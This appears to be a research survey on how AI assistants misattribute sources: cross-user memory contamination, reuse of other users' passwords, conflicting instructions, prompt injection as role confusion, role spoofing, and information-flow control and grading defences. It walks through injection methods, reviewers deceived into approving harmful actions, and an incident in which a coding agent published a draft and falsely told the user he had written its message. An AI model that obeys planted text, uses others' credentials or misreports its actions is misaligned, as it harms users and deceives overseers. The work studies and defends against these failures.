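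In that question, a compliance officer asks whose agreement they need on formatting rules. The officer's earlier message named Finance and Data Engineering. BM25 found the message, and Hindsight had rewritten it but kept the officer's name on the request, so both led to the right answer. Mem0 had reduced messages on the subject to little more than a topic label, which is a storage fault. A-Mem had kept the senders' names, but its search returned three messages by a data analyst on the same topic, which is a retrieval fault.

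Misreading was most common when people used different terms. Even with the right message in the context, the model usually answered fewer than 40% of these questions correctly. Clear labels do not always prevent misreading. In one test from *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received other users' preferences, labeled with their source and described as weak hints. Some agents still applied them to the wrong person, for instance because another user had once ordered the same drink hot.

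### One user's rule applied to another

An assistant can also wrongly apply one user's conventions to another user's request. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a count for the wrong period. Neither user made a mistake. The agent kept the first user's definition without noting that it applied only to that user's question.

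They wrote 34 harmless conventions of this kind and paired each with up to three later tasks that a GPT-4o agent could do without them. They then ran each task with the earlier exchange in the agent's shared memory or chat history. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the earlier exchange changed the result. They also tested a cleaning step, in which a language model removed personal rules from each exchange before the agent stored it.

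| Setting | Contamination rate | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well for Slack, where the shared material was conversation. In the hospital settings, the memory also held program code from earlier answers. The cleaner could delete a sentence asking for rounded costs while the saved code still rounded them. An evaluator who read only the text of the stored notes would have missed this. Users might not notice either, since 98% of the contaminated eICU runs without cleaning gave a wrong answer rather than no answer.

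These rates come from cases designed to clash, tested on an older model, so they do not measure how often contamination happens in practice. The comparison with and without the earlier exchange is still good evidence about what causes the contamination.

### Another user's password

Shared memory may contain passwords as well as facts. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separated three events: another user's login reaches the model, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes. In their simulated apps, the probability of harm is the product of three rates:

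P(account changed) = P(login exposed) × P(login used | exposed) × P(account changed | login used)

When 99 simulated users shared one store, the search returned someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. But with ordinary notes, agents used another user's login in at most 3 of 60 runs. A test that measured only how often the search returned these logins would have greatly overstated the harm.

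In a harder case, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven agents used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. DeepSeek used it in 31 of 35 runs, and an account was changed in 10 of those 31.

They tested the effect of the speaker label using notes about earlier sessions that differed only in whether they named the owner. Adding the name cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. When they labeled another person's login with the current user's name, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 used that login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, respectively. The agents evidently relied on the label, so a wrong label at storage can cause a failure that looks like the agent's own.

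The usual success score counted some of these failures as successes. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check while using another user's account. In one of these runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

Developers can prevent much of this without relying on the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which keeping separate stores, filtering entries by owner, and checking who owned the retrieved entries each stopped one user's entries from reaching another. These measures work better for passwords than for group discussions, where Ana may have a good reason to ask what Ben said about the budget.

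### Whose instruction counts

If Ana tells the assistant to plan for 40,000 and Ben tells it to plan for 60,000, the assistant also has to decide whose instruction to follow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models on this and two related problems, using fictional employees with authority levels from 1 (intern) to 10 (chief executive).

In the first scenario, people send conflicting requests and the model has to follow the person with more authority. One score measures whether it accepts the right requests:

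F1 = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

If three requests are valid and the model accepts four, including two of the valid ones, F1 is 4/7, or 57%. The score does not show whose request the model wrongly refused. A second score, execution accuracy, is the share of checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that the response meets.

In the second scenario, the model has a secret and a list of people who may see it. Some people who are not on the list try to get it by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role. Privacy is the share of unauthorised people whom the model refuses, and utility is the share of authorised people who receive the secret. In the third scenario, the model has to find a meeting time that suits all required attendees. Half of these cases give everyone's availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to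 ask for it.

Results for eight of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | F1 | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
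| Qwen3-30B | 73.2 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed secrets to people who shouldn't have them, but it also failed to give information to about four in ten of the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. Privacy also tended to weaken during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth.

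Nearly all the models did worse at carrying out instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy was 94.2% when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Yang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the conflict, but their control experiment supports that only for some models. They gave four models the requests of the people with the most authority, with no other users present. Execution accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two models may have done worse in the conflict cases because those requests were harder to carry out.

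Job titles can also mislead models about who has authority. In one variation, the prompt gave authority to whoever owned the task, often someone with a junior title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. The other three models tested showed no clear change.

The presence of other users improved privacy for some models and worsened it for others. When GPT-5.2 was alone with someone trying to get the secret, its privacy score fell from 100% to 68.1%. When it was alone with an authorised person, its utility rose from 60.3% to 99.5%. It was therefore more cautious with both kinds of user when they were in a group. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected secrets better when the other users were absent.

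For meetings, replacing the group with one organiser who knew everyone's calendar raised success by 15 to 32 points. Yang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. Some of the gain could also come from having fewer simulated users to make mistakes. When the researchers used a weaker model to play the participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the simulated users may have caused some of the failures in the group version.

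### Who is speaking to whom

In a group, the assistant also has to work out whether a remark is meant for it. For *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) generated 40 conversations in a virtual room, each with two people and an assistant. In 320 of the 1,200 turns, the words could be meant for either listener. The researchers chose the intended listener in advance and, for some turns, had the speaker face the other one. The table shows how often two models correctly answered or stayed silent on these turns, first without and then with information about which way the speaker was facing.

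| Model | Speaker faces the intended listener | Speaker faces the other listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 56.0% → 99.5% | 55.0% → 9.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.0% → 96.5% | 62.5% → 11.7% |

Al-Ratrout and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the models rely too heavily on the direction a speaker faces. That conclusion seems unfair because the wording was deliberately ambiguous, and human judges who saw only the words did no better than chance. When Tom faces Robin and asks a question that either listener could answer, a sensible person would also assume he was asking Robin, even if the researchers had chosen the other listener as the intended one. A better test would use words that clearly identify one listener while the speaker faces the other. The third model, Nemotron 3, made a more obvious mistake by replying to 61.9% of the turns that were clearly meant for the other person.

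A second experiment tested what the assistant revealed when one person asked about the other. When the models had only the asker's profile, both talked about the asker instead of the other person in nearly 30% of replies. Adding the other person's profile cut this to 6.5% for Qwen3.6 and 8.6% for Mistral. But 45.3% of Qwen3.6's replies and 25.9% of Mistral's then included something about the other person that had never come up in the conversation. Very few replies attributed one person's facts to the other, so a test for misbinding would have missed nearly all of these disclosures. Similarly, if Ben had told the assistant his budget of 60,000 in private, the assistant could correctly attribute the figure to him and still be wrong to tell Ana.

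When Al-Ratrout and colleagues told Qwen3.6 to use only what people had said aloud, disclosure on questions about unrevealed facts fell from 47.5% to 24.4%. A stricter instruction describing each profile as confidential reduced it to 8.8%. But under that instruction, the model answered only 20.5% of questions about facts that the other person had already mentioned, down from 75.0%.

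## Agent contexts that mix user instructions with tool output

In a group chat, an assistant can lose track of who wrote a message. An agent with a single user can make a similar mistake, because it also reads web pages, emails and files. If a web page contains the line "delete the drafts folder", that line is tool content, not an instruction from the user.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how software joins the whole conversation, including user instructions and tool output, into a single string each time it calls the model. Role labels mark where each message starts. Developers usually want the labels to set an order of priority as well, called the instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text, and user text outranks tool output. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material the model will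 read, hoping the model will follow it. This is partly a problem of attribution, since the same sentence can be a proper request when it comes from a user and an attack when it comes from a web page.

The labels also differ between companies. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a separate role for tool results, while Anthropic's puts them in marked blocks inside user messages, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Context Gets Root*. An evaluator who sorted a trace from Anthropic's interface by message role alone would attribute every tool result to the user.

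Even a correctly labeled tool result can contain a request the agent would normally act on, depending on the user's task. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of a company that forbids its agent to share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only needs to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the question becomes a request, and answering it would break the company's rule.

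### Three faults behind one deleted folder

Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise a web page. The page contains a planted instruction to delete her drafts folder, and the agent deletes it. At least three faults could have this result:

| Fault | What happened | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source mistaken | The model treated the line as Ana's request | How the model tracks roles |
| Rank ignored | The model identified the line as web text and followed it anyway | How the model sets priorities |
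| Wrong label | The harness gave the line to the model as a user message | The harness |

An evaluator can check for a wrong label by reading the exact text the harness sent to the model. The other two faults are harder to tell apart because the text sent and the action taken are the same in both.

### Role probes

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the answer in the model's internal activations, which they read with simple classifiers called probes. To train the probes, they took passages of web text that contained no instructions and put each passage inside each of five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical under every label, so a probe could learn only the difference that the label made. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data because user messages have the user label and also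 sound like users, so a probe could learn to detect either the label or the style.

For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe estimates the probability of each role. For the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), the estimate is:

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

Here h_t is the model's internal state at token t. Ye and colleagues measured it on a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b, changing only the labels:

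| Labels on the conversation | Average CoTness of the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

If the labels had determined how the model read the text internally, the last figure would have been close to zero. The probe gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being user text, although it was labeled "user". Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents a role's style and its label in the same way, and that the style overrides the label when they conflict.

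These three readings come from one conversation, but a larger test showed a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues relabelled user-style text as tool output in 200 real conversations, and four models still represented it as the user's with a probability of 76–88%.

The probe's readings correlated with the agent's behaviour. An agent summarised web pages that all contained the same harmful command, surrounded by different text. It obeyed the command in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70% of those where it registered most. The probe takes its reading before the model writes anything, so the agent's later explanation of its action cannot influence the reading.

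The rise from 2% to 70% shows that confusion about the source predicts hijacking. It is weaker evidence that confusion causes hijacking, because the surrounding text might also make the agent more compliant in some other way. A separate experiment on chat models supports the causal explanation. When Ye and colleagues reworded planted text but kept its argument, average CoTness fell from 79% to 29% and the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

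### Cues from content and from structure

Cues other than style can also mislead models. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content cues, such as meaning and writing style, from structure cues, such as the formatting around a message. In principle, a model could avoid errors from both kinds of cue and always identify the role correctly by relying only on real message boundaries, which the software encodes differently from any imitation of them in ordinary text.

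Edelman and colleagues tested which cues models use by showing them a conversation and asking whether a particular snippet came from a tool result. In one version, the boundaries were real but the words sounded like a different role. In the other, the messages contained random web text, which removed the content cues, and fake formatting suggested the wrong sender. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the first version but failed in the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes in the first. Ye and colleagues' account of style therefore seems to fit some models better than others.

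Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content. It then did very well on new examples of that kind, but its accuracy on a few kinds of imitation formatting rose only slightly, to 36.2%. Training against imitation formatting did not help at all with misleading content. A model could therefore do well on a test that uses only one of these cues by learning to ignore that cue, without learning to track sources.

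Edelman and colleagues also ran agents on office tasks from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. They recorded how often each agent carried out a harmful task when the user asked for it, and how often it did so when the request was in a tool result made to look like a user's message:

| Model | User asked | Planted in tool result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
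| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Opus 5 carried out fewer planted requests than Sonnet 5, but it carried out the same tasks just as rarely for the user, so its low rate reflects caution about the tasks, not an ability to tell who was asking. Sonnet 5 did treat the two sources differently. The middle column is more useful for limiting harm, and the ratio is more useful for improving source tracking. The rates are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo results because the test let planted text into tool results without the usual formatting protection.

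In further tests, Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent each part of a conversation. The models misattributed part of a tool message only when it was planted text that had fooled them. This is good evidence that they had mistaken the source, not merely ignored its rank. Asking the model is a poor live defence, though, because planted text can also influence its answer. A probe worked better. The software always has a record of each message's true role, so it can raise an alarm when the probe's reading does not match.

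### Correct source, wrong decision

Other failures happen after the model has found the right instruction. Kariyappa and Suh read the reasoning of three models that had disobeyed a higher-ranked instruction and assigned each failure to the first stage that went wrong. The model could miss or misstate the instruction, resolve the conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision and not carry it out. In one case, the system text contained an access code and an instruction never to reveal it. The user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the point that the code must not appear, but its answer contained the code.

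When the conflicting instructions were next to each other, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from resolving the conflict wrongly. As the researchers put more conversation between the instructions, the model increasingly missed the system's instruction. In the safety tests, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came from not carrying out its own correct decision. These categories don't map exactly onto the faults in Ana's case, because Kariyappa and Suh count a misattributed source as a kind of wrongly resolved conflict. They also accept that written reasoning may not fully record how the model reached its answer.

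A smaller experiment does not rely on the written reasoning. The system text told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The share of answers that followed the system's rule fell from 61.7% with one exchange in between to zero with eight. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model only whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. Evidently the model could still find the rule but did not apply it when answering.

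*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also examines the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of its conflicts with the user. A probe of the model's internal activations predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. The probe was predicting the winner rather than the source of each instruction, so the result doesn't show whether the model identified the sources correctly, let alone whether it recognised the system prompt's authority and overrode it.

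When one instruction loses to another, it is also risky to conclude that rank was the problem. A system prompt usually comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, and any of these could affect the outcome. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of instructions fixed and varied how they reached 14 open models. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72–95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23–63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

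In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation took precedence less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The drop ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and occurred in every model. However, the chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, so changing the policy's role also changed its position relative to those descriptions. The language of the instructions can also matter. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked source more often when the two sources used different languages, with an average gain of 3 points across the models.

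### Mistakes in the harness

The programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list the worst errors in a draft article. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer reports that it found five and then wrote to itself, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft, and when Dwyer objected, it replied that he had written the message.

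Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, blamed the harness for labelling the model's own text as the user's. He later added that several readers doubted this because people had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and models. Ye and colleagues' results offer another explanation, because "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would say, however it is labelled. The exact text sent to the model would show which explanation is right, but users normally see only the on-screen conversation.

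Harnesses sometimes mislabel the source of an input. Claude Code once treated scheduled tasks and automatic triggers as keyboard input, so they could approve a pending action, until an update gave them their own label. In other cases, the right label doesn't exist. The chat format of Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role and adds system text to the user's turn. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest this may be why the model gave system text no extra weight.

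The software that runs a test can also be at fault. Edelman and colleagues found that, for over 60% of the pairs of user task and harmful task, planted text could exploit AgentDojo's default runner before the agent had done anything. An ordinary score would have counted such attacks as the agent's failures. The researchers left them out of their results.

### Scoring the user's task and the planted one

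To find out how an agent handles planted text, an evaluator needs to know whether it did what the user asked and whether it obeyed the planted instruction. Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs with planted text:

| Outcome | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user's task and ignored the planted text | 60 | 60 |
| Did the user's task and obeyed the planted text | 35 | 0 |
| Failed the user's task and ignored the planted text | 0 | 40 |
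| Failed the user's task and obeyed the planted text | 5 | 0 |

Agents X and Y each score 60% when a pass requires both completing the user's task and ignoring text planted in tool output. X completes 95% of the tasks but follows the planted text in 40% of runs, while Y never follows it but often fails the task. X therefore needs better protection against planted text, and Y needs to be more capable.

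AgentDojo and a newer test, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), check the two outcomes separately. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) combines them in a single score from 0 to 2. A response gets a 1 if it does part of the task, does the task but also engages with the planted command, or is a refusal, so a model with many 1s could be weak, easily hijacked or overcautious.

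Separate scores also help in choosing a defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded 7.5% of the time against agents protected by either DeBERTa or PromptArmor, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. A third defence, CaMeL, reduced attack success to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of its tasks. All these percentages are consistent with a set of only 40 cases, in which the gap between 7.5% and 2.5% would be two cases.

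An obedience score of zero may just mean the agent did very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed no planted instructions under its default prompt, but the traces showed that it often put off financial actions when the details were unclear. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act.

The score can also be too high, because an agent may do what the attacker wanted for reasons unrelated to the attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes runs with nothing planted, and in its paper-reviewing task the model met the attacker's goal in 3% of them. *MetaPI* (2026) addresses a related problem by instructing its judge not to count any action that matches the user's own task as a successful attack. If Ana had asked the agent to clear out her drafts, deleting the folder would not be evidence that it had followed the web page's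 instructions.

### Labels that follow the data

Role labels apply to whole messages and are easily lost when a model rewrites the text. Information-flow control, an older security method, labels each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from that data. Inside an agent, these labels track where data came from, roughly as a C2PA manifest does for a media file.

The simplest version has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. When a model combines several inputs, the output gets the lowest level of trust among them:

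trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The symbol ⊔ means that the labels are joined, so if Ana's agent writes one summary of her manager's memo and a stranger's web page, the summary is untrusted, even if nearly all of it comes from the memo. Summarising it again would not make it trusted. *SPA* (2026), which applies such labels to agents that keep data between requests, has a rule that processing can never raise the level of trust. Otherwise a planted instruction could become trusted because a model had paraphrased it.

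The harness can then enforce a policy without relying on the model's judgement. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a planted instruction to forward private mail. Once that email is in the agent's context, the context is untrusted, and the policy blocks the agent from emailing an outside address.

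Two labels are rather crude for attribution, since "untrusted" does not identify whose text it was. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels that can list the sources that may have influenced a value, such as a particular website. If the web page was in the context but had no effect on the summary, the summary still has the page's label. To find out whether the page made a difference, an evaluator would have to remove it and run the agent again.

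### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels of this kind can only become more restrictive, so they tend to spread. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, reads a web page on the fourth, and has one label for its whole context. That call and the six after it are untrusted, so a strict policy could block anything important in those last six calls. Records that an agent changes using untrusted data can also become untrusted. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a payment whose amount came from an untrusted invoice, which makes the resulting account balance untrusted too.

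Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread in groups of agents. Their labels marked sensitive data instead of untrusted data, but they combined in the same way. They measured the loss as:

L = tool calls that introduce the restrictive label or run under it / all tool calls

Gregory and colleagues compared each arrangement of agents with an ideal one in which agents communicated only when one needed another's result. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, L was about 5 percentage points above the ideal when all messages passed through a central agent and about 3 points above when the agents formed a ring. Connecting every agent to every other matched the ideal, but the number of connections to monitor grows quickly, from 10 for five agents to 190 for 20. Some of the loss remained even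 in the ideal arrangement. They conclude that good design cannot prevent it entirely and that agents also need safe ways to relax labels. Their simulation used no language models, so it shows how far labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

One way to limit the spread is to keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores it in variables that the main model can pass to tools without reading. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the policies switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, so hiding the text itself reduced task completion.

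A blocked task is also easy to misattribute. If the policy stops an agent from sending a summary that Ana requested, her task fails even though the model chose the right action. An evaluator who records only the failure might try to improve the model, when the problem was a label that covered too much of the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of which parts of a context to label separately as an open challenge.

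### Graders that confuse who wrote what

Graders need to separate sources too. If a user asks for help with a crime and the assistant refuses, a safety classifier that gives the whole exchange one label may mark it harmful, which wrongly counts against the assistant. Separate labels for the request and the response avoid this. In an agent's trace, tool results also need their own label, because the dangerous text may have come from a tool rather than from the user or the assistant.

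Anthropic makes a similar separation in Claude Code's auto mode, in which models approve or block the agent's actions. One check scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and another reviews the agent's next action. If the first check flags an output and the second finds nothing wrong, the output contained planted instructions but the agent behaved properly.

Graders can also misread quotations. Suppose Ana's agent leaves her folder alone and warns her, "This page contains an instruction to delete your drafts." A grader that searches the reply for the planted words could count this warning as obedience. It is safer to check the agent's actions, in this case by checking whether the folder still exists. *Beyond Instruction Override* mostly uses programs to check the log of tool calls, and its automatic scores agreed with human annotators on 97.2% of sampled judgements.

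If the grader is a language model, it also depends on the role labels it receives. He et al. tested three coding harnesses in which a reviewing model approves risky actions. Each harness could pass text from a tool to a second agent as a user message, which the reviewer could then mistake for the user's approval. In one case, the reviewer rated an action as high-risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had approved nothing. On each harness, harmful actions got through for all 13 attack goals tested. These were deliberate attacks, so the result does not show how often reviewers make this mistake in ordinary work.

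This failure is better attributed to the harness than to the reviewer that approved the action. The reviewer judged the risk correctly but relied on a source label that the harness had got wrong. A stricter reviewer might have blocked the action, but it would also block more of the risky actions that users had approved. Keeping the original source label when text moves between agents would correct the error without blocking those approved actions.

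## Failed multi-agent runs: labelling the agent and step at fault

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator might assign the work, a web agent search for information, and a verifier check the answer. The trace usually shows which agent took each step. But the agents build on one another's work, so one agent's mistake often surfaces in a later step by another.

Suppose Ana asks such a team for the cheapest train fare from Leeds to York on Friday and gets Thursday's fare:

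| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the planner for a plan |
| 2 | Planner | Writes "Thursday" in the plan |
| 3 | Web agent | Follows the plan and finds Thursday's fare |
| 4 | Verifier | Approves the fare without comparing it with Ana's question |

The planner made the first mistake, but it was the verifier's job to catch it. An evaluator could reasonably blame either.

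In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for such cases and built Who&When, a test of whether language models can apply it. The model is given a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive error step. The test contains 184 failed runs on questions that require searching the web or reading files. The 126 "algorithm-generated" runs have at most 10 steps each, and a program assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58, called "hand-crafted", have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a system with a team of agents designed by people.

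### The rule and the annotators' guideline

The rule is a counterfactual test. For agent i's mistake at step t:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting the mistake would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

(i*, t*) = the pair with Δ(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t

In Ana's case, correcting either the planner's date or the verifier's approval could have prevented the failure. The planner's step is the decisive one because it comes first.

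Zhang and colleagues also assume that the actions after the corrected step are right. Read literally, this assumption lets a harmless early mistake count as decisive, because a run will succeed if everything after the mistake goes right.

Three expert annotators read the traces and judged what a correction would have done, without rerunning any agents. Their guideline required them to choose one agent first and then one of that agent's steps. Even when no agent had made an obvious mistake, they had to "decide one single agent". If several agents erred, they had to "choose the one that made the most serious mistake", which need not be the earliest. An annotator who considered the careless approval worse than the wrong date would therefore blame the verifier, although the formula selects the planner.

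The three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own first labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the model identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues first tested GPT-4o with three methods: reading the whole trace at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the trace contained the mistake. The table shows the percentages for agent accuracy, then step accuracy, when the model also received the correct answer to the question.

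| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| Whole trace at once | 54.3 / 12.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 25.5 | 34.5 / 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 / 24.0 | 51.7 / 6.9 |

Reading the whole trace identified the agent at fault most often, but on the shorter traces it found the faulty step less often than guessing did. None of the three methods found more than 8.77% of the faulty steps in the hand-crafted runs, whether or not they were given the task's correct answer. Combining the first two methods, by choosing the agent first and then searching only that agent's steps, found 12.28%.

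Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported these results in October:

| Model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 66.67 / 50.79 | 82.14 / 35.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08 / 52.38 | 67.86 / 35.71 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.90 / 46.03 | 78.57 / 39.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.90 / 50.79 | 57.14 / 25.00 |
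| Sonnet 5 | 57.14 / 42.86 | 67.86 / 28.57 |

The hand-crafted scores are all multiples of 1/28 and the others are multiples of 1/63, which fits test sets of 28 and 63 traces. That is about half of each group, with the rest presumably kept for training the probes described below. With 28 traces, Opus 4.8 would have found the faulty step in 11 and Opus 5 in 10. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's step accuracy is about 24% to 58%, which is too wide to rank the leading models but well above GPT-4o's scores.

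Comparing the 82% agent accuracy with the 12% for random guessing makes it look more impressive than it is. The web agent was blamed most often in the hand-crafted runs, so a model that always named it would beat random guessing without reading anything. Zheng and colleagues do not report how accurate that would be.

### What small models encode about the faulty step

Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to learn whether these models fail to find the faulty step or find it but fail to state it. They took each model's internal state at the end of every step and trained a probe to recognise the steps annotators had labelled as faulty. On a new trace, the probe scores each step, and the highest-scoring step is the prediction.

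On the algorithm-generated runs, the best of three prompts found 11–24% of the labelled steps, depending on the model, while the probes found 37–48%. On the hand-crafted runs, prompts found 4–18% and probes found 18–29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about the faulty step than their answers contain.

However, the comparison favours the probes because, unlike the prompted models, they were trained on Who&When's labels. A probe could learn signs of a mistake, but also the annotators' habits, such as where in a run they tended to place the fault.

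In a further experiment, the researchers changed the models' own answers. They found attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text) that focused on the faulty step, and linked them to the heads that most influenced the answer. Step accuracy rose above that of the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs. For Qwen 7B, it rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the algorithm-generated runs. This is better evidence that the models contain usable information about the fault, though the researchers still needed labelled traces to choose the heads.

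### How far annotators agree

All these scores treat the annotators' label as the right answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how consistent such labels are. Their test, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, including new runs of Magentic-One. Before the annotators discussed any cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha:

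α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between annotators and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators would name different agents in 70% of runs by chance, an alpha of 0.72 would mean they disagreed in about 20% of runs. If they would name different steps in 95% of runs by chance, an alpha of 0.64 would mean they disagreed in about 34%.

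A common rule of thumb is that firm conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.8 and tentative ones need at least 0.667, so the alpha for the step labels is slightly too low even for tentative conclusions. Chen and colleagues do not report how many runs had more than one labeller, so it is hard to judge how precise the two alpha values are.

The annotators later agreed on every label, but experts who often disagree at first may settle on a step that other experts would not choose. If Who&When's labels are about as consistent, a model's answer that differs from one of them is not necessarily wrong.

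TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given what each agent was supposed to do. In Ana's case, the team could still have recovered until the verifier approved the fare, so the label would be the verifier at step 4. Under Who&When's formula, it would be the planner at step 2. A model that analyzes the run correctly could still fail one of the two tests unless its prompt specifies which rule to apply.

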